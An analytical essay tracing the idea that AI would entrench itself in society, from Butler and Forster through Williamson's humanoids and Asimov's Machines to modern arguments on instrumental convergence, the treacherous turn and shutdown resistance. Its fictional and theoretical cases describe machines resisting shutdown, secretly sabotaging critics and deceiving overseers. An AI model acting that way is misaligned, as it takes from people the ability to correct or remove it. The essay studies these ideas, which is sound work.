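# Origins of the idea that AI would entrench itself in human society

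## What it means for an AI to make itself hard to remove

An artificial intelligence (AI) that entrenches itself in human society makes people so reliant on it that they leave it running even when they have good reason to switch it off. The English writer Samuel Butler worried about people's reliance on machines in 1863. Twentieth-century fiction added machines that guard their own position. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted those tendencies. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have since added arguments about how such systems might gain influence and why people who depend on them might be unable to switch them off.

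A system becomes entrenched when people would lose so much by switching it off that they keep it even when they have reason to remove it. They may lose services they can no longer provide without it. For example, if a hospital has let a program plan its operations for ten years, and the last employee who could do the planning by hand has retired, switching the program off would leave the hospital with no one able to plan its operations.

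Both terms have forerunners in the study of technology. In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, wrote about "entrenched" technologies and about "control cost", which Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain as the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Collingridge is best known for the dilemma that people could control a technology early in its life but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time they know the harms, control has become slow and expensive. A machine that could raise its own removal cost would add a new element to this dilemma, because the technologies Collingridge studied, including nuclear power and high-rise buildings, have no aims.

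### Four reasons a machine may stay on

A machine may stay on because of a physical barrier, a threat, copies elsewhere, or people's dependence on it. Stories and arguments often conflate these reasons.

A wall or a locked door may keep people from reaching an AI's kill switch, or the AI may have disabled the switch. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, reports an expert view that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would make disabling its kill switch one of its first subgoals. The study traces this to the logic of the AI's own objectives.

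A machine can make itself hard to remove by threatening people. They can reach the off switch, but they expect the machine to hurt them if they use it. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a defence computer makes this kind of threat with nuclear missiles.

Switching off an AI does not remove it if a copy is running somewhere else. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives figures that make this plausible. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards, and the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to other governments. The AI does not have to make the copies itself. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay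 written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's main model, points out that OpenAI could not have switched GPT-4 off alone, because Microsoft also ran it on its own systems.

An AI can become entrenched, in the sense defined above, through dependence alone. People can reach the switch, the machine threatens nobody, and no copy of it exists, but they leave it on because they would lose too much without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

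Threat and dependence are easy to confuse, since both give people a reason not to switch an AI off. The difference is what happens if the machine stops at once and does nothing more. If it was relying on a threat, people are now safe, but if they depended on it, they still lose what it provided.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described both kinds of obstacle in a TED talk quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*. Bostrom first said that shutting off a computer is hard once people have grown dependent on it, and asked, "where is the off switch to the internet?" He then said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch off humanity but did not, because humans are an intelligent adversary who can foresee threats and plan around them. The first point would hold even for a machine with no plans, since the internet is not an adversary, while the second requires a machine that plans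 and does not specify whether it would protect itself with walls, weapons, copies or people's needs.

Some writers also overstate the effect of dependence, which makes removal disruptive but not impossible, since people sometimes accept major disruption. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares future AI to the internet and concludes that dependence could make shutting it down "potentially impossible". Barnett more carefully rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

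### When people remove a system

A simple rule describes the choice. People remove a system when the harm they expect from keeping it exceeds the removal cost. If *p* is the probability they give to a disaster, *L* the loss it would bring and *C* the removal cost, they switch the system off when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

In an invented example, people think an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500 units, so the expected loss from keeping it is 50. They would remove it if removal meant losing 20 units but keep it if removal meant losing 80, even though they consider it equally dangerous in both cases.

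A machine can therefore protect itself by raising the removal cost or by lowering the harm that people suspect. The higher the removal cost, the more dangerous the machine can look before people remove it. With the same numbers, people keep the machine at a removal cost of 20 only if they put the chance of disaster below 4%. At a removal cost of 80, that threshold rises to 16%.

The rule depends on the harm people expect, which may differ from the harm that will occur. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, could keep *p* low by behaving well while it is weak and acting on its own goals once it is strong. Bostrom named this pattern the treacherous turn. Both routes also have innocent versions, since a system that becomes safer lowers the expected harm, and people usually lose more by removing a system that has become more useful. This makes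 entrenchment hard to police, because much of the behavior that would produce it is good service.

Real cases in which a model was easy to remove fit the rule well enough. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for how companies should respond when an AI model goes wrong, mentions that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay for toxic output and Meta withdrew Galactica for making things up. Tay had been public for 16 hours, hardly long enough for anyone to depend on it. The framework warns that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products are built around it, since a shutdown can break those products and send their users to a competitor. Companies also have milder options, such as restricting what a model may do, so the choice is rarely as stark as the rule suggests.

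*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, describes people who know that they should take a system offline but will not do it because they depend on it. Their dependence may be economic (the system earns money), operational (services would fail), political (powerful investors object) or psychological. The first three add to what would be lost by removing the system. Psychological dependence instead leads managers to underestimate *p*, because those who have staked their reputation on a project become reluctant to admit that anything is wrong with it.

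A machine can become harder or easier to remove even if the machine itself stays the same. Removal gets harder as people forget how to do the work themselves. It gets easier if they keep independent backup systems, retain human experts and rehearse the changeover, as Sienicki and Sienicki recommend. The backups have to be separate because a second copy of the same faulty system would keep the service running without removing the danger.

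The rule's weakest assumption is that "people" act as a single decision-maker. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that the costs of a shutdown fall on shareholders, employees and customers, who know exactly what they stand to lose, while the benefit is a somewhat smaller chance of an uncertain disaster, spread over everyone on Earth. In the illustration with a removal cost of 20, if the company holding the switch bears all of that cost but only 5 of the 50 in expected harm, it will keep a system that society as a whole would be better off without. The essay's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back under pressure. One reader replied that the board failed because it never gave a convincing reason. The example illustrates how those with the formal power to act may be unable to make a decision last, but it is weak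 evidence about machines because it concerns the removal of a person.

### Who brings the dependence about

In deliberate entrenchment, an AI makes itself hard to remove so that it can stay in operation. For example, it might discourage its users from keeping a backup because a backup would make it easier to replace.

Undirected dependence is reliance that grows because a machine is useful, without any person or machine aiming for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition could produce it. A firm that lets AI make its decisions works faster than its rivals, who must do the same or lose business. Commerce then moves too fast for people to understand, so firms need still more AI to keep up. They surrender authority without intending to, and switching the AI off becomes like cutting the power grid. The account is a projection, and it assumes that rivals find no profitable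 way to keep people in charge. It does show that AI could become fully entrenched in a society without any machine scheming to make that happen. *Un-unpluggability*, an online essay, argues more generally that what makes a system hard to unplug is its relation to its surroundings, and that a system can be hard to unplug without being capable enough to notice.

Selection may also leave a society with AI systems that are hard to remove. Imagine five systems, each with an expected harm of 50 and with removal costs of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. People following the rule remove the two whose removal costs are below 50. The average removal cost of those still in service rises from 60 to 80, though no system has changed or tried to do anything. An observer who arrived later would find only systems that seemed hard to remove, and might wrongly suspect that this was planned.

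*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) takes up Butler's suggestion that machines might treat humans kindly because their existence would depend on ours. It analyses lines of AI systems that sometimes fail and that humans can restore. If humans prefer to restore the systems that behave well, selection favours good behaviour, but only while the machines still need human help and humans keep giving it to the well-behaved ones. Where people depend on the machines, they may restore the ones they cannot manage without, even if those behave badly.

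A system that makes itself indispensable on purpose may behave for years just as one that is merely very good at its job would. The two differ in why they act. Entrenchment is deliberate only if the system would have acted differently had its actions not made it harder to remove.

### Why staying in operation helps with most aims

The usual explanation for why a machine would try to stay on is that staying on is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with its other goals. Most people want some money, for example, but rarely for its own sake. A machine could therefore try to stay on without fearing death or loving life.

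*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. The robot cannot play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. The reasoning is not specific to chess, and Omohundro extends it to companies and even bacteria. There are exceptions, most obviously a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that some intermediate goals would help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom counts staying in operation among these intermediate goals, provided that the agent's final goal extends some way into the future and that the agent's presence makes success more likely. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular machine, as long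 as something with the same goals carries on.

The argument has a gap, which the philosopher Gallow examines in *Instrumental Divergence*. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but most sensibly don't try to become one because it would take too much effort and they would probably fail. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. The agent has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk, and making a whole society dependent on it would delay the milk much longer. Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and finds no better than even odds that it will choose what promotes its own survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is less critical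 of the related claim about power, concluding that it has some truth but may predict little, except about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

These objections weaken the claim that almost any AI would resist removal, but they apply less to the systems that matter most here. Nobody builds AI with random desires, and an AI that runs a power grid or a company for years has a task much more like the chess robot's than the milk carrier's. Still, a reason to keep running only gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. Anyone who claims that it would deliberately entrench itself must also show that it would see people's dependence on it as a workable way to keep running, and would prefer this to hiding, copying itself or doing as its operators ask.

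### Four questions for every version

Versions of the idea differ so much that it helps to put the same questions to each.

Removing a machine that people depend on for food or defence has different consequences from removing one they depend on for convenience or company. A story that never names the service does not show that anyone would miss the machine.

Who brings the dependence about? It may be the machine, its makers, its users, or competition among all of them.

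Whether a machine intends to become hard to remove is a separate question from who or what makes it so. A machine can make people dependent on it without intending to, simply by working well. It can also take advantage of people who are already dependent.

People who depend on an AI may never order it switched off, or they may give the order and reverse it when the losses begin. They may also go through with the shutdown and suffer the losses. If the AI resists being switched off, the story is then about a barrier or a threat rather than dependence.

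## Butler and Forster: dependence on machines before computers, 1863–1909

Samuel Butler went to New Zealand to farm sheep, and soon after arriving he got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about machines and evolution, traces how he used its ideas. In late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue about Darwin's theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared there on 13 June 1863 and applied the theory to machinery. Butler later based three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) on the letter. The novel's narrator visits a country whose people destroyed most of their machines centuries earlier, after reading a treatise called "The Book of the Machines", and translates long passages of the treatise. Alan Turing, one of the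 founders of computer science, cited the novel in 1951.

### From servant to master

In Darwin's theory, plants and animals vary, and the variants that suit their surroundings leave more offspring. Butler argued that machines are selected by their usefulness to people, who keep and improve the ones that serve them well and stop making the others. His example is the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day replace clocks, making them extinct like the early reptiles.

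An obvious difficulty is that machines do not breed. The treatise compares them to red clover, which cannot reproduce unless bees carry its pollen. Nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, since the bee is part of it, and the treatise argues that people play the same part for engines. People also feed and mend the engines. The treatise lists the miners, coal merchants, train drivers and crews of coal ships, and suggests that more people probably already look after machines than look after other people.

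He then considers the objection that people must always remain in charge because they scrap any machine that stops serving them. He replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Because machines have to be useful, they spread, and people come to need them. Competition speeds this up, because anyone who neglects a better machine falls behind those who adopt it. Each step also suits most people, who will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, so he imagines machines taking over without a battle.

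Butler's argument is weakest where it moves from saying that people serve machines to saying that machines rule people. Farmers spend their lives tending wheat and would starve without it, but nobody thinks that wheat governs them. Butler needed to show that people meet the machines' requirements even when they want something else. His best attempt is the train driver in *The Machines*, the last of the three chapters. The driver can stop the engine at any time, but he chooses to stop only at stations that others have picked, because his employers supply his food and warmth. This is a good early example of people leaving a machine running when they could stop it, but the pressure on the driver comes from his employers, not from the engine.

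### What people would lose

Butler ended the 1863 letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is a rhetorical trap, since either answer supports his case. It also assumes that people who cannot do without a thing must be its slaves. But Butler identified the right test for entrenchment, which is whether people could remove the machines if they wanted to.

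A treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* supposes that every machine vanishes at once, including knives, levers and clothes, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics. Humanity would die out in six weeks. A few people might linger, but within a year or two they would be worse off than monkeys. The treatise concludes that destroying all machines is out of the question and that people should destroy as many as they can spare. The thought experiment overstates the harm of removing machines, because it also removes knowledge and counts even a rag of clothing as a machine.

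His case about steam power is much better, since it removes a single technology and explains where the loss comes from. People who gave up steam would not return to life as it was before steam, because their population has grown since then. He compares the result to a sudden doubling of the population with no increase in food. In an invented example, a country can feed 10 million people with hand tools and 20 million with steam. On the day the first engine arrives, the country can give it up without harm. Once the population has reached 20 million, giving up steam leaves 10 million people without food. Giving up steam does more harm by then, even if the engines have not changed, because people had children and built towns on the assumption that the engines would keep running.

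This is why the treatise argues for acting early, against machines it admits are harmless. The danger it describes is the speed at which they are changing. Destroying them would already cause great suffering, and waiting would make it worse. A century before Collingridge, Butler had identified the dilemma that a technology becomes difficult to control by the time its harm is plain. He had also seen why it is hard to persuade people to act early, since they must accept a definite loss now to avoid a danger that nothing around them yet confirms.

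Dependence of this kind protects machinery in general but not any particular machine. The treatise says that people can destroy a whole class of machines, and even profit by it, if they build something better, and that they suffer only when they destroy without replacing. Railways later gave up steam engines without any anarchy because they had diesel and electric ones. People need the work done, and any machine that does it will serve. An AI that wanted to protect itself through dependence would have to make people need that particular AI rather than its services, and Butler doesn't explain how a machine might do this.

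### How the Erewhonians removed their machines

The Erewhonians carry out the removal. In *Erewhon*, Butler describes a "clean sweep" of all machinery that has been in use for less than 271 years, and new inventions are forbidden. The law treats inventors as if they had typhus, a serious matter because Erewhon punishes illness as a crime. The treatise's author had asked for a limit of 300 years and would have preferred 500. The parties settled on 271 after several years of argument over a mangle, a laundry machine popular with washerwomen, which was just recent enough to be banned.

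The country sinks into misery and then into a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists win, using every modern weapon and inventing several new ones. They then wreck the complicated machines and burn the engineers' workshops and the books on mechanics. When the narrator arrives some five hundred years later, he travels on a road that used to be a railway and finds scholars studying old machines as English antiquaries study flint arrowheads.

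So removal succeeds in the novel, but it does enormous harm, much of it through a war that the treatise did not anticipate. The treatise counted the services people would lose but overlooked that some of them would fight to keep those services. Its removal rule treats people as a single decision-maker, but the Erewhonians are divided. The war may even have eased the food problem that the treatise predicted, since it left half as many people to feed, though Butler never makes the connection.

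### Selection, purpose and satire

Butler often wrote as if machines had a plan. "The Book of the Machines" declares that "they serve that they may rule" and accuses them of preying on people's love of material comfort. It also blurs the line between purpose and mechanism, attributing "a certain low cunning" to a potato that sends its shoots towards the window of a dark cellar. If this is a kind of consciousness, the treatise argues, then the higher machines may have the beginnings of it too. If it is not, then conscious human beings descended from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines might likewise descend from unconscious ones.

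None of this plays any part in Butler's reasoning about dependence. He uses the language of conspiracy, but the dependence he describes is undirected. People choose useful machines, their competitors do the same, and the population grows. A steam engine would run the same way even if running did not make it harder to remove, so its entrenchment is not deliberate.

He also insisted that he was joking. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun", then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make nonsense plausible. His intended target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which, according to the letter's editors, compared the principles of God's government in the Bible with those found in nature to argue that God had created both. In the preface to the novel's second edition,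 Samuel Butler called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and regretted that reviewers had thought he was mocking Darwin.

Butler had an obvious motive for playing down the theory to Darwin, whom he admired and did not want to offend. Still, there is little reason to doubt the main point of his disclaimer, and anyone who treats him as a straightforward prophet of machine rule takes the treatise more seriously than he did. But he was disowning the idea that machines would supplant humanity and become a higher form of life. His argument about steam and population needs no analogy between engines and animals, so the disclaimer does not undermine it.

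### Machines as extra limbs

In the novel, a second Erewhonian writer replies to the treatise, arguing that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. In his view, a spade lengthens the forearm, a pocketbook holds part of the memory, and a train is "a seven-leagued foot that five hundred may own at once". He calls human beings "machinate" mammals, who develop by adding to their bodies in this way. The Erewhonians find the treatise more convincing and destroy the machines. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition*, Butler recalled that the reply began as a separate article and eventually led him to a theory he considered sound, which he presented in his book *Life and Habit* (1877).

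If a machine is a limb, it can no more rule its owner than a leg can, so the reply is a good answer to talk of masters and slaves. But it does not make machines any easier to give up, since few losses are worse than losing a limb. The two Erewhonians could agree that people cannot do without their machines and still disagree about whether this is a misfortune.

The analogy also fits some machines better than others. A spade moves only when the digger moves it, while a steam engine with a governor regulates its own speed, and the treatise cites such devices as signs of what machines may become. Machines also differ from limbs in who owns them. The train that serves passengers as a seven-leagued foot belongs to a railway company, which can raise the fare or close the line. The second writer comes close to noticing this when he ranks people by the number of limbs they can command and finds that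 only millionaires have the full set. People who depend on a limb that belongs to somebody else have reason to worry even if the limb has no will. The analogy would fit a misaligned AI worst, because it would have aims of its own.

The second writer's one serious fear is that machines might make life so easy that the human body would wither, leaving a person "nothing but soul and mechanism".

### "The Machine Stops"

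*The Machine Stops* (1909), by the English novelist E. M. Forster, describes people who live alone in small underground rooms and rely on a worldwide Machine for everything they use, including light and air. Vashti, the main character, has no teeth or hair and can barely walk. She presses buttons for food, clothing, music, baths, literature and conversation with friends she never meets. When she feels ill, medical equipment drops from the ceiling. On a rare journey she sees a man drop a book in a passage where the floor cannot lift it back to him. Instead of picking it up, he feels the muscles of his arm to find out how they have failed him.

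Later in Forster's story, the authorities kill babies who seem likely to grow up strong, because strong people would be unhappy in the rooms. They are selecting children to suit the Machine, which reverses the process Butler had imagined, where people selected the machines that suited them.

Some things in Forster's world persist because they are hard to change, not because people depend on them. Air-ships cross the sky on a fixed timetable, mostly empty, because people find it easier to keep the service up than to stop or reduce it. Vashti dislikes her bed but cannot have a smaller one, since beds are the same size everywhere and a change would require vast alterations. People may keep a part of a system that nobody needs when it fits this closely with the other parts.

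The loss of skill shows first in small things. When sunlight comes through a broken blind on the air-ship, the attendant can only suggest another cabin, because mending blinds is not her job. By the last part of the story, nobody understands the Machine as a whole. Its designers left full instructions, but each worker has mastered only a portion of them and doesn't know how the portions fit together. Nothing makes the workers notice this gap while the Machine runs.

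Reverence for the Machine begins as a slightly embarrassing private habit. Vashti owns the Book of the Machine, a manual that tells her which button to press for every need. She glances round in case someone is watching, murmurs "O Machine!" and kisses the book three times. Her son Kuno reminds her that people built the Machine. Worship later becomes an official religion, and anyone who rejects it risks "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface, where the air is supposed to be deadly. The authorities also abolish the respirators that had allowed people to visit the surface. Worship makes people less able to suspect the Machine of harm, and the loss of the respirators makes the Machine harder to remove because it takes away their only alternative.

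It is hard to tell whether anyone intends this. HiLobrow's *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (2019) notes that the story leaves it unclear who programs the Machine. Kuno comes closest to blaming the Machine itself. After its repair equipment drags him back from an unauthorised trip to the surface, he complains that it no longer does what people want and would let them die if it could work without them. But the story never shows the Machine planning for its own survival, and people's reliance on it deepens mostly because of human committees' decisions and ordinary comfort.

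In Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the Machine breaks down gradually, without anyone trying to turn it off. Odd noises spoil the music, the bath water stinks, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, and one night the beds do not appear. People complain about each fault and then get used to it. Eventually they learn that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, itself needs repair. The air and light then fail, and the population dies underground because the Machine had supplied every need and people had no alternative.

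This case shows a limit of the simple removal rule. If switching the Machine off would kill everyone, no danger could be great enough to justify it, and people following the rule would keep it running, which only postpones the same deaths. It would have been more useful to compare a later collapse with a slow departure, begun while some people could still do repairs and live in the open air. Kuno has seen exiles surviving on the surface, so removal would have been fatal only for those who had never learned to live without the Machine. As he and his mother die, she predicts that some fool will start it again the next day, and he answers that humanity has learned its lesson.

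Forster wrote "The Machine Stops" in reaction to the technological utopias of H. G. Wells, and decades later he named *Erewhon* as a book that had influenced him. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the story as a warning about lost skills.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", also depicts people who depend on artificial workers. A factory sells the robots so cheaply that people stop working and even stop having children. The robots could have exploited this dependence by refusing to work, but they revolt and kill everyone except one builder. Only the factory's besieged managers try to exploit dependence, in their case the robots' need for the secret formula to make more robots. The managers hope to trade it for their lives, until they discover that the general manager's wife has burned it.

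## Machines that protect their own position for our good: Williamson, Asimov and Dick, 1947–1955

Between 1947 and 1955, three American science fiction writers, Jack Williamson, Isaac Asimov and Philip K. Dick, imagined machines that keep themselves in place because people built them to look after humanity, and stopping would mean failing at that task. Butler's steam engines, by contrast, ran because people fuelled them, and Forster's Machine never plans to survive. The later machines don't hate humanity, which makes them harder to argue against than Čapek's robots.

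### Williamson's humanoids

*Astounding Science Fiction* published Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" in July 1947, and Sam Moskowitz later reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time*. The story quickly reached a wide audience. Tangent Online's article on the radio series *Dimension X* lists a magazine serial in 1948, the novel *The Humanoids* in 1949 and a broadcast in April 1950.

The main character, Underhill, lives in a small town, where he sells clumsy household androids that break crockery. One afternoon he finds that a rival has opened a shop selling humanoids, slim black robots all controlled by a single brain, the Central, on a planet 109 light-years away. Their basic order, the Prime Directive, is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

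The humanoids make themselves necessary through ordinary sales methods, starting with a free trial for every home. Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts, and by evening the humanoid has cleaned the house, given their daughter a music lesson, done Aurora's hair and started on dinner. One of Underhill's own salesmen resigns because his humanoid has told him he need not work. People sign over their property in return for permanent service, and before long humanoids drive the trucks, stand at the bank's windows and assist the judges. Underhill's refusal to sign does him little good because everyone he deals with has accepted the service, and the bank responds by forcing him into bankruptcy.

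The last part of the order causes the trouble, since almost anything can hurt somebody. The humanoids take away Aurora's needles, her sweets and her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. They offer soft plastic building blocks because wooden ones have splinters. Only a humanoid can work the new doors and bath taps. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as her teacher. On other planets people sit with idle hands, and the humanoids have banned science because laboratories can produce dangerous things.

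Aurora's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His discoveries in physics had led to a war that ruined his planet, and he came to trust machines more than people. He therefore designed the Central to protect itself and the Prime Directive from all human interference. He also exempted himself from the humanoids' attention, so that they could not touch him or enter his rooms unless he asked. When he saw how people were living and went to change the Directive, the humanoids stopped him, because the Directive outranked his exemption. They exiled him, and their patrol ships turned him back the three times he tried to return with weapons.

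Sledge's last attempt to switch off the humanoids is a device, built in Underhill's garage apartment, that should destroy the Central's planet from a distance. He aims it and asks Underhill to watch the humanoids at work across the alley, but they do not stop. One of them breaks the bolt on the door and explains that the Central now has a shield, copied from a man who once tried to kill Sledge. The humanoids had known about the device and let him finish it because their fuel was limited and his invention would give them unlimited power, allowing them to run forever. They then operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, with no idea that he made them. Underhill, riding home beside a humanoid driver, hurriedly declares that he is perfectly happy too.

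azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch*, a page on a book site, quotes Williamson second-hand as worrying, after the atomic bombings of Japan, that well-meant inventions might prove disastrous in the long run. Sledge fits that description closely. He made the humanoids impossible to correct because he expected any interference to come from selfish or fanatical people, and he did not foresee that he would want to interfere himself.

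Dependence helps the humanoids spread, but a shield, patrol ships and brain surgery keep them in place. By the middle of the story Aurora hates them and asks whether the family can ever get rid of them. She would gladly accept whatever removing them involved. Williamson's characters never discuss how serious the consequences would be if Sledge succeeded. Every truck, bank counter and bathroom door run by a humanoid would stop at the same moment, on worlds where some people had not worked for decades.

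Sledge also designed the humanoids to defend the Directive, so unlike Asimov's machines, they never have to work out that they must survive in order to serve.

### Asimov's four Machines

"The Evitable Conflict" appeared in the same magazine in June 1950 and became the last story in Asimov's collection *I, Robot* that year. It is set in 2052, when a single government rules the Earth. Its head, World Co-ordinator Stephen Byerley, has asked for help from Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot behaviour.

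In each of the world's four Regions, a giant computer called the Machine plans the economy. It predicts demand, estimates how much labour each project will have and advises where factories should go. Officials and managers carry out its answers. The Machines cannot force anyone to obey, and Byerley says people follow their advice because they know it is the wisest course. Unemployment, famine and war have disappeared.

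Some Regions depend on their Machine much more than others. The Eastern Region feeds its 1.7 billion inhabitants largely on yeast, using more than two thousand strains with different diets. Its yeast industry has grown twentyfold in the decade since the Machine began work in earnest, and the Region has come to need its Machine much as Butler thought people had come to need steam. The official in charge of the Tropic Region calls its Machine a labour-saving device and thinks his people could manage without it, though perhaps more slowly and less well. His European colleague hardly cares about output and values the Machines because they have brought peace.

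The director of research tells Byerley that no human being could now check the Machines. Mathematicians designed a robot brain that could help them calculate a more complicated one, used that one to calculate the next, and went through ten such steps.

Byerley is worried because small things have begun to go wrong. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almadén in Spain are producing too little, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid off workers. In the East, waste has risen nearly a hundredfold, from about 0.001 per cent of production to just under 0.1 per cent. Byerley fears that people will lose faith in the Machines and go back to fighting one another. When he gave one Machine the steel figures and its own earlier answer and asked it to account for the difference, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

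### Sabotage or design

The director of research has assured Byerley that the Machines correct their own faults. The Northern Region's chief has told him that a Machine would reject any false figure that conflicts with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Having ruled out faulty Machines and false data, Byerley concludes that the Machines have been giving the right answers and that managers have been ignoring them.

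Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful people who resent taking orders from a computer. Its members include five directors of World Steel, a man connected with the Almadén mines, the engineer of the Mexican canal and the former head of a failed iodine plant. Byerley believes they are causing trouble so that the public will abandon the Machines and ambitious men can seize power. He plans to ban the Society and to require an oath from anyone who takes an executive or technical post.

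Modern summaries differ on this part of the plot. In COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, Byerley suspects the Society of tampering with the Machines, but in the story he has ruled out tampering by the time he accuses the Society. Deseret News (2026) describes the Machines as starting to glitch. They appear to at the beginning of the story, but Calvin concludes the opposite.

Calvin tells him that disobedience cannot be the cause, because the Machines would allow for it. Whenever a manager departs from his instructions, the Machines add the departure to the data for the next problem. Suppose, to invent an example, that a steel director always makes 10% more than he is told to. If the target were 100,000 tons, the Machine would tell him to make about 90,900, and he would produce the right amount.

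If the Machines are sound, their data are correct and disobedience cannot throw them off, the bad results must be intentional. Calvin explains why the Machines would want them:

1. The First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Machines work for everyone at once, so in their case the law protects humanity as a whole.
2. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else does.
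3. The likeliest cause of economic disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
4. The Machines must therefore put their own survival first, or, as Calvin says, "preserve themselves, for us".

The Machines protect their position by easing their opponents out of jobs in which they could do damage. The iodine plant failed because the Machine allowed a more efficient competitor to open in the same city and never advised the plant's head, Vrasayana, to modernise. The canal engineer, Villafranca, lost his position after a cave-in that killed nobody. The company that ran the mines is selling them, and Calvin expects the steel directors to lose control of their industry. The Machines are allowed to do only as much harm as necessary, so their opponents suffer little, and Vrasayana now works as an engineer at the competitor's plant.

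Calvin admits that this is a guess based on a lifetime with robots. The suspects' membership of the Society is consistent with sabotage by them as well as with action against them by the Machines. Two other details favour Calvin's explanation. Villafranca insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time, and the Eastern Region's chief was surprised that the Machine had not warned Vrasayana. Villafranca may have been lying to save his reputation, but the missing warning is hard to blame on a disobedient manager. The Eastern chief suggests a more ordinary explanation, that errors multiply as an economy becomes more complicated. Byerley dismisses it only because the director of research says the Machines cannot make mistakes.

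### Entrenchment by a well-meaning system

People in Butler's treatise keep their machinery because losing it would cause suffering, and the Machines in Asimov's story make sure that people keep them for the same reason. The more people rely on the Machines, the more harm their loss would cause, and the more firmly the First Law requires the Machines to survive. Staying in operation is an instrumental goal for them, as it is for Omohundro's chess robot, but their final goal is human welfare.

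Nobody planned the dependence itself. The Machines gave good advice, people took it, and in the East the food supply grew until it could not be sustained without them. But the Machines protect this position deliberately. If Calvin is right, they withheld a warning from Vrasayana because his failure made them safer, so their conduct meets the test for deliberate entrenchment.

Asimov's Machines protect their position without making their removal more damaging. Members of the Society for Humanity expect to gain power if the Machines go, so the damage that deters everyone else does not deter them. The Machines take influence away from these people and leave it with those who would rather keep the system. They already decide which factories prosper, so they need neither brain surgery nor the missiles with which Colossus later defends itself.

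The method depends on secrecy, and Calvin gives two reasons for it. The first is that people would be unhappy and hurt in their pride if they learned that the Machines were managing them, and the First Law forbids the Machines to make them unhappy. The second is that people might resist. Calvin says that if the Machines decided humanity would be better off as farmers or herders, they would move it in that direction, preferably without saying so. Nobody outside could tell whether the Machines were keeping a secret out of kindness or to get their way. Secrecy also keeps suspicion away from them. Byerley sees the damage, blames the Machines' critics and is ready to give up some civil liberties to defend the Machines. Calvin predicts that they would obstruct his ban on the Society as well, though Asimov never explains why they should protect it.

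The argument for self-preservation has a gap between its third and fourth steps. If losing the Machines would harm humanity, they could prevent that harm either by making sure they survive or by making their loss less harmful. They could train human planners, build up food reserves and hand over one Region at a time, perhaps starting with the Tropics, whose chief already believes he could cope. This would satisfy the First Law just as well. Calvin considers only the sudden destruction of the Machines, which makes their survival look like the only safe course. A Machine might still be right to reject a gradual handover if people would then return to war, but people would have to trust its prediction.

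The argument also depends on its first step, which replaces a law protecting each human being with one protecting humanity. The original law would forbid a robot to ruin Vrasayana's business, but the new one permits it if the Machine judges that the total harm will be smaller. Calvin concedes that no person knows what humanity's ultimate good is, so nobody can state the goal the Machines act on, and nobody can check their methods either. She says that the ultimate good might be life on farms, life in cities, a rigid caste system or complete anarchy, and that only the Machines can work out which.

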